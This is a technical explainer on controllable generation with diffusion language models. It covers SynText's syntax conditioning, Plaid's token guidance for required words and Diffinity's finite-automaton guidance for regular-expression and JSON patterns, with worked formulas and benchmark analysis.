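Instead of steering a frozen model, developers can train a diffusion model to take syntax as an input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Syntax-Guided Diffusion Language Models with User-Integrated Personalization*, did this with SynText, a system of two diffusion models in sequence. The first generates a part-of-speech sequence from noise. The second generates the text, and at every denoising step it consults the first model's output through cross-attention:

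$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q(x_t)\,K(s_0)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_M}}\right).$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy text, $s_0$ holds the vectors for the part-of-speech sequence, and $d_M$ is the dimension in which the model compares them. The matrix $A$ determines how much each tag influences each text position. The model trains on real texts paired with the tags that spaCy, a standard language-processing tool, assigns to them, so it learns to write words that suit the tags.

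Such a model needs no tagger or inner loop of gradient updates at generation time. It also needs no fluency weight, because the syntax is part of the language model's own prediction and there are no separate gradients to balance. But it accepts only the kind of condition it was trained on. Adding parse trees to SynText would mean retraining the text model, whereas a user of Diffusion-LM would train a parser and leave the language model unchanged. Training on a condition also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The fine-tuned models in the restaurant test scored lower on trees and spans, although they were autoregressive, and a diffusion model trained on the same condition might do better.

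Unlike Li and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues wanted more varied sentence structures and closer imitation of personal style, without requiring users to supply a tag sequence. In a collection of Yelp reviews, they found more adjectives in positive reviews and more verbs and pronouns in negative ones, so a model that plans its parts of speech first can learn these patterns. They report that their model produces better text and controls style more closely than autoregressive and diffusion models of similar size.

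They also point out that in the two-stage design, a mistake in the generated tag sequence passes into the text, and the text model can't correct it. In a second design, the two stages overlap, so the model can revise the tags based on the emerging text. That suits a system that generates its own syntax, but it would suit a user with a fixed target less well, because the model could change the tags to fit the words.

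## Steering toward required words without training a classifier

Li and colleagues had to train a tagger or a parser to steer Diffusion-LM toward a given syntax, because the model does not output parts of speech or phrases. Required words are easier to steer toward in Plaid, because its network outputs token probabilities at every denoising step. If the constraint $c$ is that position 5 holds "Paris", the probability the network assigns to "Paris" at that position is the $p(c \mid x_t)$ in Bayes' rule. A separate classifier would have to learn the same prediction from the same noisy latents. Gulrajani and Hashimoto therefore used token guidance, which adds the gradient of the network's token log-probabilities to each denoising step.

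The paper illustrates the method with hand-picked samples and reports no success rate. The samples show that guidance can produce the requested text, but not how often it does.

### How the gradient changes the prediction

The effect of the gradient is easiest to see for an ideal denoiser, one whose probabilities are exactly right. Let $\hat x_0$ be its ordinary prediction of the clean vectors, and let $\hat x_0(c)$ be the prediction it would make if it knew that the finished text would meet the target. With signal share $\alpha_t$ and noise share $\sigma_t$, the direction toward probable text is $(\alpha_t \hat x_0 - x_t)/\sigma_t^2$. The direction toward probable text that meets the target is the same expression with $\hat x_0(c)$ in place of $\hat x_0$. By Bayes' rule, the guidance gradient is the difference between the two:

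$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\,\big[\hat x_0(c) - \hat x_0\big].$$

Adding this gradient with guidance scale $s$ therefore has the same effect as replacing the denoiser's prediction with

$$\hat x_0 + s\,\big[\hat x_0(c) - \hat x_0\big].$$

In a toy example, "cheap" has the embedding (1, 0), "good" has (0, 1), and the prediction at one position is (0.7, 0.3). If the target there is "good", a scale of 1 moves the prediction to (0, 1), the embedding of "good". A scale of 2.5 moves it to (−1.05, 2.05), well past that embedding.

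Guidance also changes the other positions. If "good" at position 4 makes "food" more likely at position 5, then $\hat x_0(c)$ shifts toward "food" at position 5, and guidance moves the prediction there in the same direction.

With an ideal denoiser and very small steps, a guidance scale of 1 would place the word every time. A trained network falls short of this partly because its probabilities are approximate, and partly because training optimizes those probabilities without directly optimizing their gradients, so two networks could predict words equally well and still respond differently to guidance.

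### A word or phrase at a fixed place

For one token $w$ at position $i$, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $w$ there. For a span of $k$ tokens that starts at position $i$, Gulrajani and Hashimoto multiply the probabilities over the positions:

$$p(c \mid x_t) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p\big(w_j \text{ at position } i+j-1 \mid x_t\big).$$

In one example, the text had to begin with "A year ago in Paris," and end with "Wow, what a great day!", and the model wrote the middle. The score for such a target is a product over all the required positions at both ends.

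As with a tag sequence, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and guidance is strongest for the least likely token. The product treats the positions as independent, although words in a phrase often depend on one another. Suppose a place name is either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The network gives "New" a probability of 0.5 at the first position and "York" 0.5 at the second. The product for "New York" is 0.25, but the true probability is 0.5.

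The error can also make guidance too strong. With an ideal denoiser, the term for "New" already moves the second position toward "York", because "York" always follows "New" in this example. The term for "York" adds the same movement again, so at a scale of 1 the two terms together push the second position as hard as a single correct term would at a scale of 2. Guidance toward a long, predictable phrase may be considerably stronger than its nominal scale.

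Positions also refer to tokens, not words. If the tokenizer splits the first word of a sentence in two, the third token belongs to the second word. A word may have more than one tokenization. The word "cat" could be one token, or "ca" followed by "t", and a score for the single token ignores the two-token version.

PlaidQ holds the embeddings of its prompt fixed throughout generation. A user who knows where a required word should go could fix that word's embedding in the same way instead of using guidance. However, Plaid might handle a mixture of clean and noisy positions less well than the evenly noised texts it was trained on. The method also does not work when the word may appear anywhere.

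### Giving one word more weight

A user can multiply each token's log-probability by its own weight:

$$\sum_{j} \lambda_j \log p\big(w_j \text{ at its position} \mid x_t\big).$$

Gulrajani and Hashimoto illustrated this with the opening "Let's talk about law and medicine." In one version they gave "law" a weight of 10 and "medicine" a weight of 1, and in another they reversed the weights. Both words belong to the opening in either case, and the weights are meant to change what the rest of the text is about.

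The formula for an ideal denoiser shows how this could work. At the positions after the opening, guidance adds the change that "law" makes to the prediction with a weight of 10, and the change that "medicine" makes with a weight of 1. If "law" makes "court" more likely and "medicine" makes "patient" more likely, the text leans toward "court". But the weights have no fixed relation to the balance of topics, so a weight of 10 does not mean ten times as many sentences about law. A large weight can also move predictions far outside the region of ordinary embeddings.

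### A word anywhere in the text

If the word may appear at any position, there is no single token probability to raise. Gulrajani and Hashimoto average the word's probability over all $L$ positions:

$$p(c \mid x_t) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p\big(w \text{ at position } i \mid x_t\big).$$

One Plaid example requires the word "Donald" anywhere in the text. Plaid can also steer away from a word, and another example combines the two by requiring "Donald" without "Trump".

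The average is the probability that a position picked at random holds the word. That is a different event from the word appearing at least once. If the positions were independent, the probability of at least one occurrence would be

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L}\Big(1 - p\big(w \text{ at position } i \mid x_t\big)\Big).$$

For a text of 64 tokens, the two scores compare as follows:

| Probability of the word at each position | Average over positions | Logarithm of the average | Probability of at least one occurrence |
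|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 0.008 | −4.85 | 0.5 |
| 1 at one position, 0 elsewhere | 0.016 | −4.16 | 1 |
| 1 at two positions, 0 elsewhere | 0.031 | −3.47 | 1 |
| 1 at four positions, 0 elsewhere | 0.063 | −2.77 | 1 |
| 1/64 at every position | 0.016 | −4.16 | 0.635 |

One certain occurrence of the word meets the user's request, but the average is then only 1/64. A second occurrence doubles it, and it reaches its maximum only when all 64 positions hold the word. Each further occurrence raises the logarithm by less than the one before (by 0.69 for the second, 0.41 for the third and 0.11 for the tenth), but always by more than zero. The probability of at least one occurrence is already 1 after the first, so its gradient does not push toward more.

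A sampler that follows the averaging formula should therefore favour texts that repeat the word. A program that sums the probabilities instead of averaging them has the same tendency, because the logarithm turns the division by 64 into an added constant, whose gradient is zero.

A larger guidance scale strengthens the effect. A finished text with $n$ occurrences has a score of $n/64$, and a guidance scale of $s$ in effect raises that score to the power $s$. If the unguided model writes twice as many texts with one "Donald" as with two, a scale of 1 makes them equally common. A scale of 2.5 multiplies the ratio of two-occurrence texts to one-occurrence texts by $2^{2.5}$, about 5.7, so texts with two become almost three times as common as texts with one. A score based only on whether the word appears at least once would leave the original ratio unchanged.

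The language model's probabilities limit the repetition. Suppose the word has a probability of 0.99 at one position and 0.2 at another. Under the averaging formula, a small rise in the network's raw output for the word at the second position raises the score by 0.13 times as much. If the second probability is 0.001, the factor is only 0.001. The formula therefore encourages repetition mainly where the word is already plausible under the model. Names often recur in news stories, so a second "Donald" might look natural, and a reader could easily miss the repetition in a few chosen samples.

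All of this is inferred from the formula, and the size of the effect in practice is an open question. A direct test would count how often the required word appears in each guided sample and compare those counts with the counts in unguided samples that happen to contain the word.

The last row of the table shows another weakness. A small chance of the word at every position scores the same as one certain occurrence, even though rounding would probably not produce the word if the chances stayed that small. The score for at least one occurrence is also too high here, at 0.635 for a text that may well not contain the word after rounding.

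The average has the advantage that it equals the expected number of occurrences divided by the length even when the positions are not independent, while the product in the other formula requires independence. Early in generation, the two behave almost identically. If the word has a probability of 0.00001 at every position, the sum and the probability of at least one occurrence are both about 0.00064, and their gradients nearly agree. They differ more once some position is likely to hold the word. Replacing the average with the other score would require no extra training, since both use the same token probabilities.

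### A measured success rate

In *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni tested Plaid's token guidance against Diffinity, their own system. Diffinity also runs on Plaid, but its score is the probability that the text matches a whole pattern. They compared the two on three kinds of pattern that token guidance can approximately express:

- *Prefix*: a given word is the *n*-th word of the text, with *n* between 1 and 5.
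- *Suffix*: a given word is the *n*-th from the end, with *n* between 1 and 3.
- *Appearance*: two given words both occur somewhere, in either order.

The benchmark had 20 patterns of each kind, with words drawn from the 100 most frequent in English. It used texts of 64 tokens, 1,024 denoising steps and 20 samples per pattern. At a guidance scale of 2.5, token guidance satisfied the patterns in 59.4% of samples on average.

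The paper compares this with 92.9% for Diffinity, but that figure appears to be Diffinity's average over all its natural-language patterns, including harder kinds. Diffinity's rates on these three kinds were 95.7%, 96.8% and 92.5%, which average 95.0%. On the same kinds of pattern, the gap is therefore probably about 36 points instead of 33. With 60 patterns in the comparison, either gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

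Token guidance's 59.4% success rate is harder to interpret than the gap, because the paper doesn't break it down by kind of pattern. If token guidance succeeded on 80% of both the prefix and the suffix patterns, its rate on appearance patterns would be about 18%. If it did equally well on all three, the conclusion about required words would be much more favourable. The benchmark also has no pattern that requires just one word, at any position. Appearance patterns require two words, and if each appeared independently in 77% of samples, both would appear in only 59%.

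The choice of words could make the task easier than many real tasks. A 64-token text often contains "the" or "of" without any guidance, so some appearance patterns would succeed by chance, whereas a rare word would seldom appear unguided.

Other features of the test could make token guidance look worse than it is. The patterns specify positions in words, but Plaid's positions are tokens, so some failures may come from a word placed at the right token position but the wrong word position. Kim and colleagues also chose the scale of 2.5 because it worked best for Diffinity. The two scores have different gradients, so using the same scale does not make them equally strong, and token guidance might do better at another scale.

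Even so, token guidance did far better than the trained classifiers in the same paper, whose best average satisfaction rate across the natural-language patterns was 2.27%, although that average covers more kinds of pattern, including ones that depend on word order. The classifiers recognised compliant text fairly well, and guidance raised their scores, but the higher scores seldom led to text that met the pattern. For required words, token guidance has the advantage of using the diffusion model's own token probabilities, which are also used in rounding.

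Text quality results were mixed. For each pattern that both methods could solve, Kim and colleagues took each method's compliant sample with the lowest perplexity under Llama 3.1. The perplexity of these samples averaged 10.4 with Diffinity and 25.7 with token guidance. Across all compliant samples, token guidance did slightly better, averaging 55.65 to Diffinity's 60.27. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Diffinity's higher success rate. If token guidance succeeds mostly on easy patterns, its average leaves out the difficult ones, where fluent text is harder to write.

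Perplexity does not detect repetition within a text either. In another part of the benchmark, ten failed Diffinity samples that repeated phrases had a perplexity of only 19.6, but a language model rated their fluency 1 out of 100.

Token guidance requires a gradient through Plaid's full 1.3-billion-parameter network at every step. Diffinity computes the same gradient and does further calculations, and it took 73.6 seconds per sample with a small automaton, compared with 33.3 seconds for unguided Plaid. Token guidance should therefore take no more than about twice as long as unguided sampling on similar hardware.

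### Other results for required words

Diffusion-LM's 81.2% success rate on semantic content partly measures how often it includes required words, since a target such as "Japanese" usually has to appear by name. Diffusion-LM used a trained classifier and wrote only restaurant reviews. Plaid learned from general web text, where a required word has to fit a much wider range of subjects, so Diffusion-LM's higher rate doesn't show that classifiers are better for steering toward required words.

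Researchers may have been slower to measure such control because of their other priorities. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes how emphasis shifted from theoretical advantages and elegance to performance. Researchers wanted to match large autoregressive models, and many seem to have expected discrete diffusion to get there sooner. RePlaid, a stronger model from *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively*, would be a good model on which to repeat the test of token guidance.

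*Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025) constrains a discrete model with a projection, which moves a sample back into the set of texts that satisfy the rule, rather than with an added gradient. Its tests include writing a sentence whose third-to-last word is "mankind". The paper reports no violations and a perplexity of 17.9, while a masked diffusion model without the projection broke the constraint in over half of its outputs.

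## Steering toward word order, patterns and formats

Token guidance can make a word more likely at a fixed position or somewhere in the text. It can't express the rule that "orange" must come after "apple", that exactly two words must separate them, or that the text must contain a valid data record. Such rules depend on how tokens at different positions fit together, so scoring a text against them requires processing it from left to right and tracking how much of the rule it has met so far.

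Diffinity, the system from *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*, uses a finite automaton to steer text toward a pattern that the user writes as a regular expression. It computes from Plaid's token probabilities how likely the text is to match the expression, and adds the gradient of the log of that probability to each denoising step.

### Regular expressions and finite automata

A regular expression describes a set of strings. A vertical bar means "or", so `c(a|u)t` describes "cat" and "cut". A dot stands for any character and a star for zero or more repetitions, so `.*apple.*orange.*` describes every text in which "orange" appears somewhere after "apple".

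A deterministic finite automaton checks whether a string fits such an expression. It has a fixed number of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. A rule gives the next state for every pair of current state and symbol. The automaton reads the string one symbol at a time and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. Every regular expression has an equivalent automaton, and the sets of strings that such automata recognise are called regular languages.

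The rule about "apple" and "orange" needs three states if each word is a single token: waiting for "apple", waiting for "orange", and done. When the tokens are uncertain, a program can track the probability of each state instead of listing every possible text. Suppose a text has three positions. In order, the probabilities of "apple" are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and those of "orange" are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

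| After position | Waiting for "apple" | Waiting for "orange" | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The text therefore has a 42% chance of containing the words in the required order and a 2% chance of containing them in the opposite order. A score based on each word's average probability across positions would be the same for both orders.

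A rule that only requires a word to appear somewhere in the text needs an automaton with two states, "not yet seen" and "seen". The automaton's acceptance probability is the probability that the word appears at least once, so automaton guidance doesn't share the averaging formula's tendency to repeat a required word.

### Aligning the automaton with the tokenizer

Regular expressions describe characters, but Plaid generates tokens, and each tokenization of a word such as "cat" has its own probability. The word's total probability is the sum of these, so an automaton that recognised only one tokenization would underestimate it.

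Diffinity therefore converts the character automaton into one that reads tokens:

1. It splits the automaton's transitions until each reads a single character.
2. For every token in the vocabulary and every state, it follows the token's characters through the automaton. If they lead to another state without breaking the rule, it adds a direct transition for the whole token.
3. It removes single-character transitions for characters that are not tokens themselves.

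For the token "ca" in the expression `c(a|u)t`, the second step adds a transition from the start directly to the state after "a". Kim and colleagues prove that the new automaton accepts a token sequence exactly when all its tokens belong to the vocabulary and their joined text matches the expression.

Alignment also handles the mismatch between words and tokens that affects token guidance. A rule about the third word of a text refers to spaces and letters, so it works whether the first two words take up two tokens or five. However, the result can be large. A dot in the expression matches nearly every token, so each state where a dot applies can have about as many outgoing transitions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. An expression such as `.*to.*and.*` can therefore produce more transitions than a detailed data format that allows few characters at each point.

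### From token probabilities to a gradient

At each denoising step, Diffinity arranges Plaid's token probabilities in transition matrices, one per position. The entry for moving from state $i$ to state $j$ at position $k$ is the total probability of the tokens that cause that move:

$$M_k[i][j] = \sum_{w:\ \delta(i,w)=j} p(w \text{ at position } k \mid x_t),$$

where $\delta(i,w)$ is the state that follows $i$ after token $w$. Multiplying the matrices in order gives the acceptance probability for a text of $L$ tokens:

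$$P(x_t) = \mathbf{p}_0\, M_1 M_2 \cdots M_L\, \mathbf{f}.$$

The row vector $\mathbf{p}_0$ puts all the probability on the starting state, and the column vector $\mathbf{f}$ has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other state.

The paper's example uses the pattern `c(a|u)t`, with a text of three positions and a vocabulary of five single letters. The automaton has five states: the start, after "c", after "a", after "u", and the accepting state after "t". The current latent gives a probability of 0.7 to "c" at position 1, 0.3 to "a" and 0.5 to "u" at position 2, and 0.5 to "t" at position 3.

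| After position | Start | After "c" | After "a" | After "u" | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The result is 0.28, the sum of the probabilities of the two valid paths, 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105 for "cat" and 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.175 for "cut". The rows no longer add up to 1 because texts that have broken the rule are dropped. The first matrix also contains the 0.1 probability of "a" at position 1, but this entry has no effect because the automaton cannot be in the state after "c" before it has read anything.

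Listing the paths would work for two words, but a 64-token text with a loose pattern may have far too many valid versions to list. The matrix method needs only one probability per state at each position.

The guided denoising step is then

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\log P(x_t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon,$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is Plaid's ordinary mean for the next latent, $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance and $s$ is the guidance scale. This is the recipe from image generation, with the acceptance probability in place of a trained classifier. The gradient passes back through the matrix product and then, as in token guidance, through Plaid's network.

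The gradient with respect to the network's raw output for token $w$ at a given position equals the token's probability among accepted texts minus its ordinary probability. In the example, every accepted text begins with "c", so the gradient for "c" is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and for the final "t" it is 0.5. At position 2, "a" accounts for 0.105 of the accepted texts' total probability of 0.28, or 37.5%, and "u" accounts for the other 62.5%, so their gradients are 0.075 and 0.125. Among accepted texts, "a" and "u" keep their original ratio of 3 to 5, so the pattern adds no preference between "cat" and "cut".

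### What the acceptance probability leaves out

Kim and colleagues prove that the matrix product gives the exact acceptance probability under the position-wise token distribution, which treats positions as independent, as token guidance does for phrases. They describe the acceptance probability as the exact probability, given the current latent, that the finished text will fit the pattern, but their proof does not establish that broader claim.

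Suppose the model again writes either "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, and the pattern accepts both. The true probability of a match is then 1. Multiplying the word probabilities, each 0.5, gives 0.25 for each city, or 0.5 in total. The calculation assigns the other 0.5 to "New Angeles" and "Los York", which the model would never write.

This error can also push the text in a direction that the pattern does not require. If the model gives New York a probability of $q$ and Los Angeles $1-q$, the calculated acceptance probability is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.5$ and rises toward 1 as either city becomes certain. At $q = 0.6$ it is 0.52, and its gradient pushes the text toward New York. The guidance should be zero, since both cities are valid. A pattern that allows several answers may therefore make the model produce its most likely answer more often.

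The calculated probability can also be too high. If the pattern accepted only "New Angeles", the calculated probability would be 0.25 when the true value is 0, so guidance would push toward a phrase the model never produces.

In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) apply similar calculations to masked diffusion models, which start with blank positions and fill them in. In their example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but choosing each character independently can produce the invalid "..". They claim their method is exact only for the position-wise ("mean-field") distribution at each step, and note that sampling exactly from the model's full distribution over valid texts is intractable.

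*Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) proves for masked models that exact sampling at every step does not guarantee exact sampling overall. Suppose the model would write "New York" with probability 0.4, "New Haven" with 0.2 and "Los Angeles" with 0.4, and the pattern forbids "New Haven". The other two should then be equally likely. But the position-wise probabilities are 0.6 for "New" and 0.4 for each of "Los", "York" and "Angeles". Multiplying these gives 0.24 for "New York" and 0.16 for "Los Angeles", a ratio of 3 to 2. If the model then fixes the first word and predicts the second again, it writes "New York" 60% of the time.

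Thimmaiah and colleagues correct this bias by generating several weighted candidates at once, as sequential Monte Carlo does for autoregressive models. Their proof does not cover Diffinity, which moves continuous vectors and never finalizes a word partway through generation. But both systems use token probabilities that ignore dependence between positions, so there is no more reason to consider Diffinity exact over the whole process.

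A low acceptance probability also does not always mean that the text will fail. The probability is calculated as if each position drew its token at random, but Diffinity takes the most probable token when rounding. In the example with "cat" and "cut", the probability is only 0.28, yet if "t" is the most probable letter at position 3, rounding produces "cut" every time.

All these errors shrink as the noise disappears and the model becomes nearly certain of each token. They matter most earlier, when guidance shapes the whole text.

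### Results by kind of pattern

Kim and colleagues, who published the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested Diffinity on 180 regular expressions. Seventy describe JSON, a format in which programs exchange data as named fields, such as `{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}`. A JSON schema lists the fields a record may contain and the type of value each one takes. The other 110 describe ordinary language. They include the prefix, suffix and appearance patterns used to test Plaid's token guidance, along with these kinds:

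- *Between-n*: one word comes before another, with exactly *n* words between them, where *n* is 1, 2 or 3.
- *Between, unbounded*: one word comes before another, at any distance.
- *Word length*: the text contains at least one word of exactly *n* letters, with *n* from 1 to 10.

The tests used ten word-length patterns and 20 languages of every other kind. For each JSON schema, Kim and colleagues generated ten samples instead of 20, and they used 256 denoising steps instead of 1,024 to save time. The other settings, a text length of 64 tokens and a guidance scale of 2.5, were the same as in the comparison with token guidance.

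In the table, satisfaction is the share of samples that fit the pattern. Pass@10 is the share of patterns for which at least one of the first ten samples fits. Perplexity is computed with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and fluency is a rating out of 100 by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity and fluency cover only samples that fit the pattern.

| Kind of pattern | Satisfaction (%) | Pass@10 (%) | Perplexity | Fluency |
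|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 68.4 | 91.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Prefix | 95.7 | 100.0 | 66.5 | 32.2 |
| Suffix | 96.8 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 36.8 |
| Appearance | 92.5 | 100.0 | 58.5 | 34.7 |
| Between-n | 85.5 | 95.0 | 58.7 | 33.3 |
| Between, unbounded | 93.8 | 100.0 | 57.4 | 33.3 |
| Word length | 95.0 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 43.3 |

Word order is the clearest advance over token guidance, which cannot specify it. Diffinity put two words in the right order in 93.8% of samples, slightly more often than it included two words in any order. That difference is too small to mean much with only 20 random patterns of each kind, but the similar rates suggest that requiring an order adds little difficulty.

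An exact distance between the words seems harder to enforce, though a single pattern may account for much of the difference. One of the 20 between-n patterns failed in all of its first ten samples. If it failed in all 20 samples, the other 19 patterns had an average satisfaction rate of 90%.

JSON failures were also concentrated in a few schemas. A pass@10 of 91.4% means that Diffinity succeeded at least once on 64 of the 70 schemas and never on the other six. On those 64, it succeeded about three times in four. If every schema had the same 68.4% chance of success per sample, a given schema would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing ten times in a row, so some schemas must be much harder for Diffinity than others. Drawing more samples may be of little use for the six that always failed.

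The word-length result is weaker evidence for the effect of guidance. Most English passages of this length contain words of three, four and five letters, so many of these patterns would be matched without any steering. The JSON perplexity is not comparable with the others, since braces, quotation marks and repeated field names are easy to predict.

### Stronger guidance and its effect on the text

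Kim and colleagues found that satisfaction rose with each increase in the guidance scale. The table shows the lowest and highest scales they describe, with unguided Plaid for comparison. The perplexity and fluency figures are for the language patterns.

| Setting | JSON satisfaction (%) | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided Plaid | – | 61.6 | 46.0 |
| Scale 1.0 | 30.4 | 73.6 | 39.4 |
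| Scale 2.5 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 35.8 |

Under ideal conditions, a scale of 1 would satisfy every pattern the model can meet, so the 30.4% for JSON shows that the real system is far from ideal. Likely causes include the independence assumption, errors in the network, and the smaller number of steps used for JSON. Kim and colleagues suggest that Plaid also drifts from valid JSON because its training data contained little similar text.

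Raising the scale partly compensates for this, but the result no longer follows Bayes' rule. Results improved with each increase up to 2.5, the highest scale tested, so the best scale may be higher.

Perplexity and fluency give conflicting results about quality. Perplexity is slightly better at a scale of 2.5 than without guidance, and Kim and colleagues conclude that guidance barely reduces quality by that measure. Fluency falls by 6.6 points at a scale of 1 and by another 3.6 at 2.5, a total loss of about ten points out of 46.

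They suggest that strong guidance lowers perplexity by preventing early breaks in the pattern that would need large corrections later. Alternatively, strong guidance may make the text more predictable without making it better. Higher guidance scales reduced variety in image generation, and repetition lowers perplexity. Texts that Jiang and colleagues made by repeating a passage had a perplexity 69% below that of real web text. The fall in fluency is compatible with this second explanation. Comparing repetition and variety at each guidance scale would help to distinguish the two explanations.

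### Where the record ends

Plaid always produces the full 64 tokens, even after a special end-of-text token. A short JSON record therefore needs something around it, and the choice of filler has a large effect on the success rate. Kim and colleagues compared three patterns:

| What the 64 tokens must contain | Satisfaction (%) | Pass@10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any text, the record, any text | 68.4 | 91.4 |
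| The record, an end-of-text token, any text | 56.8 | 86.5 |
| The record, then only end-of-text tokens | 33.6 | 68.8 |

The headline figure of 68.4% is for the loosest pattern, which allows other text around the record, so a program still has to find the record within the output. With the pattern in the middle row, the program can discard everything after the first end-of-text token, as most software does. The middle row's figure of 56.8% is more relevant for that use.

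Only 5.1% of Plaid's unguided samples contain an end-of-text token, so a run of dozens of these tokens is very unusual for the model. The difficulty probably comes more from Plaid's training than from the automata, and a model that had learned to finish short texts might do much better.

The lower two rows may also cover fewer schemas. A pass@10 of 86.5% is impossible with 70 schemas, since 60 successes would give 85.7% and 61 would give 87.1%. If the missing schemas were those with large automata, the rates for the stricter patterns could be somewhat too high.

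### Keeping the model's preferences

Guidance should rule out invalid texts without changing which valid ones the model prefers. To test this, Kim and colleagues wrote patterns that let a sentence begin with either "It" or one alternative. The alternative was "The", "The first" or "The first rule of Fight Club is", each less likely than the one before. They drew 200 samples for each pattern and compared the ratio of the two beginnings with the ratio Llama 3.1 assigns them.

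| Beginning compared with "It" | Samples with that beginning : with "It" | Ratio | Ratio under Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 169 : 30 | 5.63 | 10.10 |
| "The first" | 5 : 176 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| "The first rule of Fight Club is" | 0 : 180 | 0 | 0.00000126 |

Diffinity's ratios fell in the right order and by roughly the right amounts. The ratios for GPT-2 Small with token masking stayed between 1.2 and 1.7 because it selects the first word without accounting for how unlikely the rest of the phrase is.

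The test is too rough to show that Diffinity preserves Plaid's own distribution. Llama 3.1 is a different and much stronger model, and Plaid may prefer other beginnings. A better reference would be the ratio of the same beginnings in many unguided Plaid samples. The results also differ noticeably from Llama's ratios. By those ratios, about 18 of the 181 valid sentences should have begun with "The first", but only five did.

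The independence assumption could explain such a shortfall. "First" is more likely after "The" than it is at the second position in general, so multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates the probability of "The first". A single-word beginning such as "It" does not have this problem. If this is the cause, Diffinity will tend to be biased toward options that require short phrases over those that require long, predictable ones.

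### Time and memory

Diffinity usually takes two to three times as long as unguided Plaid, and longer with large automata. The slowest part is filling the matrices, because Diffinity sums a probability for every transition at every position. The running time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of transitions, and even the smallest automaton in the benchmark has 71,735 of them.

One of Diffinity's data structures grows with the number of transitions, and its transition matrices grow with the square of the number of states. With more than 3 million transitions, these structures can take up more memory than Plaid itself. Kim and colleagues expect that better engineering could reduce the overhead by a factor of ten to a hundred, but they did not build such a version.

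Dang and Ermon speed up the computation for a masked model in two ways. Their program groups the tokens that cause the same move and adds up their probabilities once. It also multiplies neighbouring pairs of matrices in parallel, then pairs up the results and repeats. For 64 positions, this takes six rounds instead of the 64 sequential steps needed to multiply from left to right, although each round involves more arithmetic.

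On 200 function-calling tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model Dream took 24.3 seconds per sample without constraints, 51.9 seconds with left-to-right multiplication (114% overhead) and 25.4 seconds with pairs (4% overhead).

Diffinity could use the same pairing, because matrix products give the same result however they are grouped. The saving would probably be smaller, because Diffinity spends much of its time filling the matrices, which pairing does not speed up, and also has to compute a gradient through Plaid's network. Grouping tokens addresses the slower part more directly.

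### Formats beyond the reach of the automaton

Kim and colleagues began with 100 schemas, ten from each of the ten categories in JSONSchemaBench, a public collection, and kept 70 for the benchmark. They removed ten that they could not express as regular expressions, for example because the schemas contained nested objects or lists of unlimited length, and another 20 because the aligned automata had more than 230 states or 7.5 million transitions. If Diffinity had failed on all 30 removed schemas, its satisfaction rate over the original 100 would have been about 48%.

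Nesting is difficult because an automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. To check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, it must track which brackets are still open, and with unlimited depth no fixed number of states is enough. A 64-token text can contain only a limited number of brackets, so an automaton can in principle handle every format at that length, though it may be far too large to use.

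Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, calculate how fast such automata grow. With $g$ types of bracket and a maximum depth of $d$, the smallest complete automaton has

$$1 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{d} g^{\ell}$$

states. Three types of bracket nested up to five deep require 365, which is already more than Diffinity's limit of 230.

Allowing fields in any order causes similar growth, because the automaton has to track which fields the text already contains. There are $2^k$ possible subsets of $k$ required fields, so eight fields need at least 256 states. A developer can avoid this by fixing the order, but then the score treats every other order as a mistake, even though JSON allows any order.

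DConstrain avoids the problem by storing the list of completed fields separately while it runs. It handled every schema in a standard function-calling benchmark with fields in any order, whereas a conventional automaton method could prepare only 71% to 86% of them. DConstrain works with diffusion models that choose actual tokens during generation. Adapting the idea to Diffinity would be harder, because a noisy latent gives many tokens some probability at every position. Computing the gradient might require tracking a very large number of possible field lists at once.

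### Using other continuous models

Kim and colleagues tested their method only on Plaid, and it depends on Plaid's token probabilities. The overview *Continuous diffusion language models* explains that most continuous models predict vectors directly instead. RePlaid is a natural candidate for a second test because it keeps much of Plaid's design, and Jiang and colleagues plan to release an open-source version.

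Embedded Language Flows (ELF) would need more work. It generates vectors that depend on the surrounding words and converts them into tokens with one final pass through its whole network. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) replaced that pass with a linear formula applied to each position separately. The formula produced the same token as the full network 97.17% of the time.

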